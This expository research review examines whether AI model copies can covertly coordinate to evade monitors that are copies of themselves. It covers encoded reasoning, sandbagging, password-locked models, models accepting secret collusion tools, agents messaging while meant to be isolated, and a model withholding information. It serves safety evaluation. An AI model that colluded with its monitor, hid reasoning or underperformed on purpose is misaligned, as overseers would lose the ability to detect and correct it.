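
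### Extra computation from meaningless tokens

Dots and other filler tokens give a network more places to compute. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a very small transformer, with 34 million parameters and four layers, could learn to use them. It had to decide whether any three items in a list summed to zero. Each item was a short row of digits, and only the last digit of each sum counted. A list of 12 items has 220 trios but only 66 pairs. The network could add one pair at each dot, then check all the pairs at once for a matching third item.

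On lists of 12, the model was right 100% of the time with dots. Without them, a model trained for five times as long reached 66%, which was close to chance. But the first model had learned to use the dots from worked examples that split the problem into independent pairs. Models trained only on sequences with dots got no benefit from them. Worked examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones also failed to teach the skill in eight of nine attempts. Ordinary written reasoning usually has that dependent form, so Pfau and colleagues thought language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler such as dots. Earlier tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no gain from filler.

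Some much larger models now benefit, without special training, from filler between the question and the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short chains of equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when the models had to recall two facts and add them, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters improved slightly on one kind of problem and not at all on addition.

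The equations involved only a few steps that depended on earlier ones. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but doesn't let it do more steps in sequence, because the model doesn't choose the dots and so can't use them to record a result. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 computed the intermediate values in the same order with filler as without it, from lower layers to higher ones. The dots seem to have given it more places to carry out a calculation that already fitted within its layers. The dots didn't visibly help the Qwen3 models with the rotation puzzle.

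Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, as one would expect if the words carried no message. But the activations did carry information. When Brauer and colleagues copied the activations at 100 dots from one problem into another, the model gave the first problem's answer 13% of the time. They could also identify the intermediate values from the activations alone in 82% to 94% of the problems that the models had solved.

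A developer has access to a model's activations and may be able to read reasoning there that is missing from the text. But Brauer and colleagues chose problems whose intermediate values were numbers or names, and no model was trying to hide them. They expect that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to find.

### Putting the reasoning into the words

Encoded reasoning could get around the limit on depth, because the model can write an intermediate result in disguise and read it back. This is hard because the same words have to advance a calculation and look like ordinary text. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, found that prompted frontier models could not reason and conceal the reasoning at once, although concealment alone improved across generations in some model families. Skaf and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters learned to encode simple reasoning after training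 penalised certain words. These results are compatible, because training can produce an ability that prompting fails to bring out, and the small model's tasks were simple.

Copies of a model would share any code it learned in training. But Skaf and colleagues studied a model that wrote text for its own use, so their result doesn't show that a monitor with different instructions would recognise the code or act on it.

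OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning harder to check by reading. But this could happen if a model leaves reasoning unwritten, misreports it or encodes it.

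## When a small model fails to coordinate, is it unable or badly tested?

In Shirnin and Kudelya's word game, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got its message past the inspector on only 14 of 300 word pairs. The model may be unable to do better, or it may have misunderstood the rules, refused to play, run out of tokens, needed a better prompt or more training, or failed on purpose.

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what they do on a particular test. A student who knows the subject can still fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers often warn that a language model's good score may not reflect real ability, but seldom consider that a bad score may conceal it.

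A tester can separate these explanations by changing one thing about the test at a time.

| Explanation | What the tester changes | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood instructions | Lets the model pass the message openly | It still fails |
| Refusal | Sets an innocent task that needs the same skill | It succeeds |
| Too few tokens | Raises the limit and counts unfinished answers | More answers are complete and the score rises |
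| Poor prompt | Tries several prompts, then checks the best on new problems | The best prompt still does well |
| Too little training | Trains the model on examples and tests it on new problems | The score rises |
| Deliberate underperformance | Looks for scores below chance, or trains on a few correct answers | The model avoids right answers, or improves suddenly |

If none of these changes helps, the most likely explanation is that the model can't coordinate, though the tester may have missed a prompt that would have worked. The tester also needs a baseline without the instruction to coordinate, because the instruction can make results worse. It seems to have strengthened some models' bias toward the first of two options.

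Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded on 69% of the pairs in the open version of the word game, so confusion about the basic rules probably can't explain most of its drop to under 5% in the discreet version. But the discreet version added an instruction about the inspector, which the model may have handled badly. A larger token allowance would also be worth trying, since DeepSeek V4 Pro often ran out of tokens in the same game.

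### Small models and demanding tests

The format of a test can matter more for small models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using an easy and a demanding format for each kind of question. To test grammar in the easy format, they checked whether a model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding format, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical, so it also had to understand the question and answer with a 1 or a 2.

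For most tasks, Hu and Frank measured the gap between formats in log odds. If a model is right with probability *p*, its log odds are

ln[p / (1 − p)].

A small model that scored 75% in the easy format and 55% in the demanding one would have a gap of 0.90 in log-odds (1.10 − 0.20). A large model that scored 90% and 85% would have a gap of 0.46.

The gap between the easy and demanding formats shrank significantly as models grew on three of the four tasks (grammar, predicting the last word of a passage and continuing patterns of digits), but not on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The digit result is less convincing because the easy format let models choose from a list, while the demanding one made them write the answer. Models are much more likely to guess the right digits from a list than to write them by luck, so guessing alone could produce a large gap in weak models. Guessing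 can't explain the grammar result in the same way, since both formats had two options, but that result was only just significant (p = 0.046). All 13 models were base models, so the gap might differ in models trained to follow instructions.

A tester with an open model can use the easy format for coordination too. Suppose a receiver assigns the first description a 90% probability when the first word is the target, and 70% when the second word is. If it always gives the more probable answer, it chooses the first description every time and never succeeds on a pair. The fall from 90% to 70% shows that the sender's message had some effect, but someone who saw only the answers would report a complete failure.

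It isn't always clear which difficulties a fair test should remove. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles, on which models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles required counting, which models do badly without a tool. In a real review, two copies would have no explanation of the game and no list of answers, so coping without these aids is part of colluding. Providing them in a test helps show what a model can do at its best but makes the test less like a real review.

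### What prompting, sampling and training can reveal

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) says that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. One successful prompt can therefore show that a model has an ability, but however many prompts fail, another might still work. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability being tested. It can ask a model to translate like a professional, for example, but can't include a French–English dictionary. Similarly, a prompt in a coordination test shouldn't tell both copies to choose the alphabetically earlier word, because that would give them the means of coordinating.

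Repeated sampling, which means running the same prompt many times, can reveal an ability that a model shows only occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. But a receiver that guesses between two words will also almost certainly be right at least once in 10 attempts, so the tester has to compare the overall success rate with the rate expected from guessing. Colluding copies couldn't benefit from their best attempt unless they knew which one it was.

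Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by hiding abilities in open models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the good ones, also often recovered most of the performance, provided that the weak examples used to start it off were not too weak.

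A coordination test usually ends in a short answer, so a tester might need hundreds of examples to train a model for it. Those examples can give away the convention. If they all show two copies choosing the alphabetically earlier word, training teaches the rule that the copies were supposed to find themselves. A better test would train a model to coordinate on several kinds of problem, then test it on a new kind that needs a different rule.

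### When training creates the ability

A rise in the score after training doesn't show that the model had the ability before, because the training may have taught it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In the paper's auditing game, one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password, and another team had to identify those two. Both of them, Cedar and Oak, came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so they were open but not small.

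The detecting team spent 160 person-hours without training the models and classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompting was misleading because harmless models sometimes improved as much as the sandbagging ones, even when the prompts were unrelated to the task. The team then spent another 80 person-hours with training allowed and classified two of the five correctly. In later analysis, training on a single correct example recovered the hidden performance of both Cedar and Oak.

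But the training did more than remove the lock. It raised Oak's score on a set of computer security exercises by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. A harmless model gained 10 points on science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one example. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. A tester who didn't know this might conclude that the models had been hiding their skill.

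Some of the smaller gains may also be noise. The team trained on the example many times and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. If a model's true score is 50% and the evaluation has 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The best of ten independent measurements would exceed the true score by about 8 points on average, even if training had no effect. Successive versions of one model aren't independent, so the overestimate would be smaller. A tester can avoid it by choosing the version on one set of questions and measuring its score on another.

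Testing the trained model on other tasks didn't settle the matter either. Cedar, which underperformed broadly, improved on other tasks after training on almost any single task. Oak, which underperformed on only one task, hardly improved on it after training on others, even though it was able to do it. A harmless Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 10 points on reasoning problems after training on a programming example.

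If the same training also improves a comparison model that has nothing to hide, the tester can't attribute the whole gain to hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses this kind of check to look for attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) that, when altered, reveal hidden ability but hardly change an honest model's accuracy. It also applies the check to existing methods, including fine-tuning and prompts with five worked examples.

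Skaf and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model learned to encode its reasoning under training pressure, so the result doesn't show that the model could do so before. But an ability that training creates can still be dangerous, because a developer whose training applies similar pressure could produce the same ability by accident.

### Failing on purpose

A tester who can't train a model can look for scores below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from clinical tests of whether someone's symptoms are genuine. People who don't know the answers to two-option questions get about half right. If they get far fewer right, they must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. But small models told to underperform tended to favour a particular position in the list of answers instead of avoiding the right one. If the right answer appears equally often in each position, their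 scores stay near chance and the test misses them.

Before filtering, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 8.67% in the word game, where guessing would give 25%. This isn't evidence of deliberate failure, because a habit of choosing one position can also push the score below 25%. A receiver with this habit would still be right in about half of the 600 individual trials, so those trials are a better test of deliberate failure. A receiver that guesses has only about a 5% chance of scoring below 46.6% on them.

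With an open model, the tester can also add random noise to the weights, as Tice and colleagues did in work described in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can improve a sandbagging model by disrupting whatever holds its score down. A higher score therefore suggests hidden ability. If the score doesn't rise, that doesn't prove the model was unable, because the noise may have damaged the ability as well.

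### What 300 failures can rule out

Even a well-designed test can miss a rare ability. Suppose a model succeeds with the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Zero successes in 300 trials give a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the model's success rate, because a model that succeeded 1% of the time would still fail all 300 trials about 5% of the time.

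Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded on 14 of 300 word pairs (4.7%), with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2.8% to 7.7%. The interval estimates how often the model would succeed on similar pairs under the same conditions. These successes don't show that the model sent a signal each time, since a receiver that strongly prefers one position would also succeed on a few pairs by chance. A tester could check this by reversing the order of the descriptions in the 14 successful pairs and seeing whether the receiver still finds the target.

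These limits depend on the trials being independent. If the 300 trials were 30 puzzles repeated ten times each, and the model always gave the same answer to a puzzle, there would effectively be only 30 trials. Zero successes would then give an upper limit of about 9.5%. More trials also can't correct for a bad prompt. If the model misunderstands the prompt, ten thousand failures would give a very precise estimate of how well it does with that prompt, but wouldn't show how well it would do with another.

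Even a 1% success rate could matter, because a company could run hundreds of reviews a day. If two copies attempted to collude in 500 independent reviews, they would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming nobody noticed the failures. If the developer detected one in ten failed attempts and stopped the copies at the first detection, their chance of succeeding before then would be only about 9%, however many reviews they had.

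Rare successes also matter because training can make them common. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a model with a 1% success rate would produce about ten in every thousand tries. If training rewarded their results, a test that found no successes in 300 trials could soon be out of date.

### Offering models a chance to collude

A model that can collude might still decline to. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, measured willingness by offering models a secret advantage over other players in two games. In Liar's Bar, four players bluff about their cards and challenge each other's claims. In Cleanup, players compete for apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river.

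One tool lets two players exchange private messages, and the other gives both of them secret advice. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. A model can refuse without penalty. If it accepts, it chooses a partner, who must also agree for the tool to work.

Zeng and Rudzicz made these offers to eight open models that they ran themselves and four models that they accessed through the providers' online services. Ten of the twelve accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. The four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each received each of the two offers 500 times, and they accepted all 4,000 offers. Zeng and Rudzicz calculate a 95% interval of 99.91% to 100% for this acceptance rate, but it applies only to the standard wording. The table shows what percentage of private-message offers each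 model accepted under six wordings.

| Model | Standard | Neutral | Designer not mentioned | "Unfair" removed | Ethical warning | Warning and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81.2 | 42.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.6 | 50.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 19.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
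| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-7B went from always accepting to always refusing when the offer no longer came from the game's designer. Removing the word "unfair" cut its acceptance rate to 19.2%, the opposite of what one would expect if unfairness made it refuse. The tool being offered was the same each time, so neither the model's acceptance nor its refusal reliably measures its willingness to collude.

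The small models' acceptance of secret tools is also hard to interpret because they accepted fair tools just as often. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered them strategic help that was available to every player, all four accepted every time. They may have accepted the secret tools because they accept most offers of help, although their responses to the ethical warnings show that they could refuse. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted the fair tools and always refused the unfair ones under the standard wording, but it accepted 58% of the neutral offers of private messages.

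Removing the instruction to maximise points and survival cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of secret advice from 100% to 14%, but it didn't change the acceptance rates of any of the eight models that Zeng and Rudzicz ran themselves. An experimenter's instructions can therefore account for much of a model's apparent willingness, but the effect varies by model.

Zeng and Rudzicz later tested four newer proprietary models, with 50 offers in each condition. When the prompt didn't mention an observer, all four accepted every neutral offer of private messages. When the prompt described the messages as unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 6%, GPT-5.5 accepted 10%, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted none and Claude Opus 5 accepted all. Sonnet 5 also refused every neutral offer if the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that couldn't see its decision. A model may therefore refuse during a test because it was told that someone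 is evaluating it.

Two small models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, could work together in Liar's Bar once they had a private channel. Their average challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their private messages included an agreement not to challenge each other. These figures come from only three runs, and games in the same run share a history. Still, they suggest that small models that fail to coordinate silently may manage a simple joint plan when they can discuss it in plain language.

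The study's offer gave models the idea of colluding, the means and a list of partners, so it doesn't measure their tendency to collude spontaneously. To measure that, a tester would have to give models an ordinary way to communicate, say nothing about secret alliances, and count how often they formed one. An author model seeking a lenient review would have to initiate the collusion, while its monitor would be more like the invited partner, which only has to agree. Among the four small models, every invited partner did agree, but they were different models playing a game that allows bluffing, so their answers are weak evidence of how a monitor would treat misconduct by its own copy.

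## What do results on small models say about frontier models?

Most outside researchers can't download or retrain a frontier model, so they study small open models and hope that the results carry over. Applied to monitoring, the argument runs like this:

1. Copies of small models fail to coordinate.
2. A safeguard in which one copy reviews another works on small models.
3. The same safeguard will therefore work on stronger models.

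The first premise holds in many tests, although a poor prompt or a low token limit may explain some of the failures to collude. The second may be true only because of the first, since copies that can't collude don't test the safeguard. The conclusion also requires that either stronger models can't coordinate or the safeguard would work even if they could.

Some safeguards don't weaken as the model they check becomes more capable. A compiler, for example, rejects a program with a syntax error no matter how capable the programmer is. But when the monitor is a copy of the model it reviews, a more capable model is a better reviewer and possibly also a better colluder.

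Let *h* be the share of sabotage that a monitor catches when it isn't colluding, and *c* the share of cases in which the copies collude and the monitor lets the sabotage pass. The safeguard then catches

(1 − c) × h.

Suppose *h* is 80% for a small model, 88% for a medium-sized one and 95% for a frontier model, and *c* is 2%, 5% and 60% respectively. The safeguard then catches 78% of the small model's sabotage, 84% of the medium-sized model's and only 38% of the frontier model's. A developer who tested only the first two would see the safeguard improve with model size and have no reason to expect the drop.

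*c* could jump from 5% to 60% without any sudden change in the model. Suppose collusion requires a model and its copy to settle on a convention, send a signal, read it and act on it. If each of these four steps succeeds 47% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 5% of the time. If each succeeds 88% of the time, all four succeed about 60% of the time. Steady progress on each step can therefore leave the overall score near zero for a long time and then raise it quickly. Testing the steps separately would give earlier warning. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) similarly argues that scoring a whole exchange of hidden messages can't fully show how models encode and decode them.

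### How much a failure should change the estimate

A small model's failure is still some evidence about a frontier model, and Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much. Let *C* mean that the frontier model can coordinate covertly and *F* that small models fail the test. Then

P(C | F) = P(F | C)P(C) / [P(F | C)P(C) + P(F | not C)P(not C)].

If we start with a 30% chance that the frontier model can coordinate, we can assume that small models always fail if it can't, and fail 90% of the time even if it can. Out of 1,000 such situations, the frontier model can coordinate in 300, and small models fail in 270 of those. They also fail in the other 700, for a total of 970 failures. The frontier model can coordinate in 270 of those 970 situations, or about 28%, so seeing small models fail lowers the estimate by only about two percentage points.

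Now assume that small models fail only 30% of the time when the frontier model can coordinate. They fail in 90 of those 300 situations and in all of the other 700, so the frontier model can coordinate in 90 of the 790 situations where small models fail, or 11%. The same experimental result is now much more reassuring, because small models would have passed the test more often if the frontier model could coordinate.

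Testing more small models may not help. If ten of them each had an independent 90% chance of failing, ten failures would lower the estimate from 30% to 13%. But if all ten fail for the same reason, such as being unable to conceal anything while solving a problem, the first failure lowers the estimate to 28% and the other nine don't change it.

In this example, a small model's success is more informative than its failure. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a small model passes even though the frontier model can't coordinate, perhaps because random variation inflated its score. Where small models rarely pass, a success then raises the estimated probability that the frontier model can coordinate from 30% to 68%. Where they usually pass, it raises the estimate to 94%.

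A success in a small model shows that a mechanism exists. Skaf and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model learned to encode simple reasoning, so the skill doesn't require a huge model. But the rate at which a small model succeeds may not carry over to frontier models. The strength of subliminal learning, for example, varied widely even between models of about the same size.

The rate could also fall as models improve. When Karpov screened models for the ability to conceal a supplied message, the lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the easiest version, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused and returned empty answers. But a refusal is weak evidence about ability, and a model with hidden aims might not refuse if concealment served them.

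### Do small models fail because they collaborate badly?

Whether 28% or 11% is closer to the truth depends on why small models fail. If they can't work together even when they can talk openly, they would also fail a covert test, and we would learn very little from that failure about what frontier models could do.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested open collaboration in 32 models. Two copies of a model had to find a route through a maze on a six-by-six grid, but each copy's map hid about half the squares. They could write whatever they liked to each other for up to 50 turns, and had to agree on every move. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the route. As a baseline, a single model received both incomplete maps and solved the maze alone.

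To measure progress, the researchers compared the shortest route from start to goal, *a*, with the distance still left from the last valid position, *b*:

score = (a − b) / a.

A pair that stops two squares short on an eight-square route scores 0.75. The table shows results for some of the models paired with their own copies.

| Model | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
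| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.86 | 67% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| Command R7B | 0.16 | 0% |

Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone, a drop that Davidson and colleagues call the collaboration gap. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone but almost never finished one with its copy. The drop was especially large in distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Command R7B, with about 7 billion parameters, is the only small open model in the table. Its pairs solved no mazes, but the Command models' scores may understate their ability because they sometimes reported that they had finished when they hadn't.

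Some of the gap between solo and paired play may come from differences in procedure rather than poor collaboration. A model working alone proposed a whole route and could then check it, while a pair had to agree on one move at a time.

One of the failures is directly relevant to tacit coordination. Two copies of Grok 3 described squares by pairs of numbers, but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. The mismatch wasn't obvious because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), look the same in either order. The copies had identical weights but started from different maps, and they adopted different conventions. An author and a monitor also start from different text, so they could fail to coordinate in the same way.

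The stronger models usually avoided this by spelling out a convention at the start. In its first message, o3 described its map, stated how it would number the squares and asked for the information it lacked. GPT-4.1 mini explained a few symbols and suggested a move. Across 53 pairings of models, a score for how well the partners had established common ground correlated with their success at 0.69. This is only an association, as Davidson and colleagues point out, and language models did the scoring.

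They also ran an experiment that comes closer to showing cause. They had o3 write only the opening message, then had two copies of a weaker model continue. This substantially improved the results of both weaker models they tried, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have given away the route. These models were much better at following a good convention than at establishing one. Bringing in o3 later helped less.

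That suggests one reason why small models might fail at covert coordination. Copies that can't agree on how to number squares while talking freely are unlikely to agree on a convention without talking. The 90% failure rate in the Bayesian example may therefore be too low for an elaborate joint plan, and a developer can infer almost nothing about frontier models from small models' failure at such a plan.

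That explanation is weaker for a simple signal. Solving a maze takes a long exchange, while a monitor that already shares a convention with the author needs only one bit. In the word game, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B struggled mainly with concealment, and two small models carried out a simple joint plan in a bluffing game once they had a private channel. A small model's failure to hide a simple signal is more informative than its failure to hide a complex plan, because the model can already send the signal when it doesn't have to hide it.

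Frontier models have less trouble with open collaboration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages with each other. The agents communicated openly rather than through steganography, so the finding doesn't show that they could have hidden the messages from a reader.

### Capable models that don't cooperate

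A more capable model can also cooperate less. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and 20 rounds to complete tasks. Each task needed four pieces, most of which other copies usually held. A copy that sent a piece still kept it, and was neither penalised nor rewarded for sending it. The researchers told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50% as many tasks as an ideal group would, while copies of the stronger o3 completed only 17% as many.

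To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ideal, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information, and report that weak performers often explicitly wrote that they had decided not to help. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models with this problem.

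Automating the requests may itself have lowered some scores. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. A model that was simply unwilling to share should have done badly in both versions. Perhaps the software sent more requests than o3-mini could handle in a turn. That could also explain part of o3's low score, though o3 answered only 60% of requests in the ordinary game.

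A strong model that colludes poorly in a test may collude better when its incentives change. The copies tested here had no stake in each other's success beyond an instruction, but copies that shared a hidden aim would.

Yadav and colleagues also report that general capability, measured by people's votes in Chatbot Arena, didn't predict performance (the correlation was 0.16). But they tested only eight models, and the usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

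Six models have published scores in both this game and the maze experiment, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.14. o3 ranked first in the mazes but fifth at sharing information, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked fifth in the mazes but second at sharing information. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but these reversals are a reason to doubt that even open collaboration is a single ability.

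### Does coordination improve with scale?

Results on small models don't generalize to frontier models if coordination improves enough with capability. The table compares models from the same family or developer.

| Study | What the models had to do | Comparison | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Agreement | Match a copy's choice without visible reasoning | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano | Smaller |
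| tbaylabs | Match choices after visible reasoning | Llama models of several sizes | Larger |
| Aharon and colleagues | Divide discs with a person | gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | Larger |
| Shirnin and Kudelya | Signal discreetly to a copy | Two Gemini and two Qwen models | Larger |
| Shirnin and Kudelya | Signal discreetly to a copy | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | Smaller |
| Karpov | Conceal a supplied sequence | Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 | Newer |
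| Karpov | Solve a problem in concealed form | Five Claude and GPT models | None, since all scored near zero |
| Davidson and colleagues | Solve a maze with a copy | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | Larger |
| Davidson and colleagues | Solve a maze with a copy | Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini | Smaller |
| Yadav and colleagues | Share information with copies | o3 and o3-mini | Smaller |

The table deliberately includes the exceptions, so counting its rows would be misleading. In the maze experiment, for example, larger models and those that reasoned before answering generally did better. Aharon and colleagues also conclude that size helped more consistently than extra reasoning.

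Something other than a real advantage in coordinating could explain the four cases in which the smaller model won. Random variation may have inflated GPT-4.1 Nano's score, DeepSeek V4 Pro often ran out of tokens, and o3 seems to have withheld information. Grok 3 mini was reportedly built for its size instead of distilled from a larger model, which might have prevented the losses seen in other small models.

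The evidence that larger and newer models coordinate better also has weaknesses. gpt-oss-120b worked with people, not copies of itself. The Claude Opus models differ in their training as well as their release dates, and newer GPT models did worse than GPT-4.1 on the same concealment task because they refused more often. Larger and newer models may plausibly coordinate better, but nobody has measured the trend well enough to predict the next model's score.

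The smallest models in most of these comparisons are also too large. A developer relying on small models wants to know what happens between a few billion parameters and the frontier. Apart from the Llama series, nearly all the models in the table are closed or too large for an academic group to train easily. Aharon and colleagues did test much smaller models, but a tendency to choose the first option could account for much of the agreement between those models.

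### Small models as substitutes

Small open models are worth using even if they predict frontier models poorly, because researchers can run the same experiment thousands of times and change one thing about the model itself, as Tang and colleagues did with the starting weights of their Pythia models. Nobody outside a large company could do that with a frontier model, and few people inside one would get the budget. Davidson and colleagues warn that even repeating their maze conversations, which required no training, would probably be too expensive for many laboratories.

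Open weights also give the researcher control over the test. Shirnin and Kudelya reached their models through an online service, where a provider can update a model without notice. They also couldn't control how the closed models divided their token allowance between reasoning and the answer. Karpov had to leave the Gemini family out of the test of hidden reasoning, because the test required separate reasoning to be off and no current Gemini model guaranteed that. This excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best performer in the word game.

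Researchers can also look inside an open model to see why a signal failed. It may never have formed, formed but not reached the text, or reached the text and gone unread. The prediction for frontier models depends on which of these happened. If the receiver detects the signal but a tendency to choose the first option overrides it, slightly better training might make the signal work. If the sender never represents a plan, the ability is probably further off.

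Critics answer that researchers have this control only over models that lack the ability to collude. Inspecting a model that can't hide a plan won't show what a hidden plan looks like, and a detector that raises no alarm on such a model may have had nothing to detect. Training the model to coordinate partly answers this objection, but the trained skill may be cruder and easier to catch than one a frontier model would develop.

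Small models are useful for learning whether a mechanism can exist and how it works, but results on them are a poor basis for setting an upper limit on what a stronger model can do. The claim that a copy is a safe monitor requires such a limit.

Small models' abilities change over time, so a conclusion about them from 2024 may not apply to models of the same size two years later. *Who Takes the Lead?* (October 2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, solved 49 of 50 mazes alone, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50 and Command R, an earlier open model, solved 11. The mazes were too easy to separate the top two, and solo scores don't measure how well a model coordinates with a copy of itself.

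### Testing the strongest open models

One remedy is to run the experiments on the most capable open models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the frontier by about four months. If the ability to coordinate lagged by a similar amount, a test on the best open model would show roughly what frontier models could do about four months earlier.

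The ability to collude may not rise with general capability. A general capability index combines scores from many tests, so two models can have the same total but different strengths. If few of those tests measure how well a model predicts its copy or conceals a signal, we can't tell from the index which model is better at either. OpenAI's o3 is generally more capable than o3-mini but did much worse at sharing information. Training a model to work in teams or to refuse requests for concealment could also change its coordination considerably without changing its index score much.

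The lag in coordination could therefore be longer or shorter than four months. In the word game, gpt-oss-120b succeeded less than half as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro after filtering, but that gap can't be converted into a lag in months because the two models differ in age, size and developer.

Even a four-month lag between open and frontier models could matter. If each step in the four-step example succeeds 60% of the time for the best open model and 75% of the time for the frontier model, all four steps succeed 13% of the time for the open model and 32% for the frontier model. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so the model that most needs monitoring may be more capable than any model in a public comparison.

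The strongest open models are too large for most academic groups to retrain. These groups could sensibly use small models to develop a test and find its flaws, then run the finished test on the largest open model they can manage.

### Assuming the ability

The other remedy is for the developer to assume that copies can coordinate, rather than try to prove that they can't, and ask whether the oversight system as a whole would still catch serious misconduct. The answer then doesn't depend on how well anyone elicited the ability to coordinate, or on whether the next model will have it.

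This approach makes small models more useful, because an experimenter can give both copies a convention instead of waiting for them to find one. A small model can then stand in for a more capable colluder. The maze experiment suggests this can work, since a single message from o3 supplied much of what the weaker models lacked. But because the experimenter has to choose the convention, a safeguard that catches it might miss a different one that a frontier model would find for itself.

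The developer also has to decide how much collusion to assume. If the copies can collude perfectly and leave no trace, the monitor is worthless and there is nothing left to test. It is more useful to assume something specific, such as that the copies share a convention and can pass one bit but can't exchange a detailed plan. The developer still needs evidence about capability to choose between such assumptions, but the safety claim no longer depends on that evidence alone.

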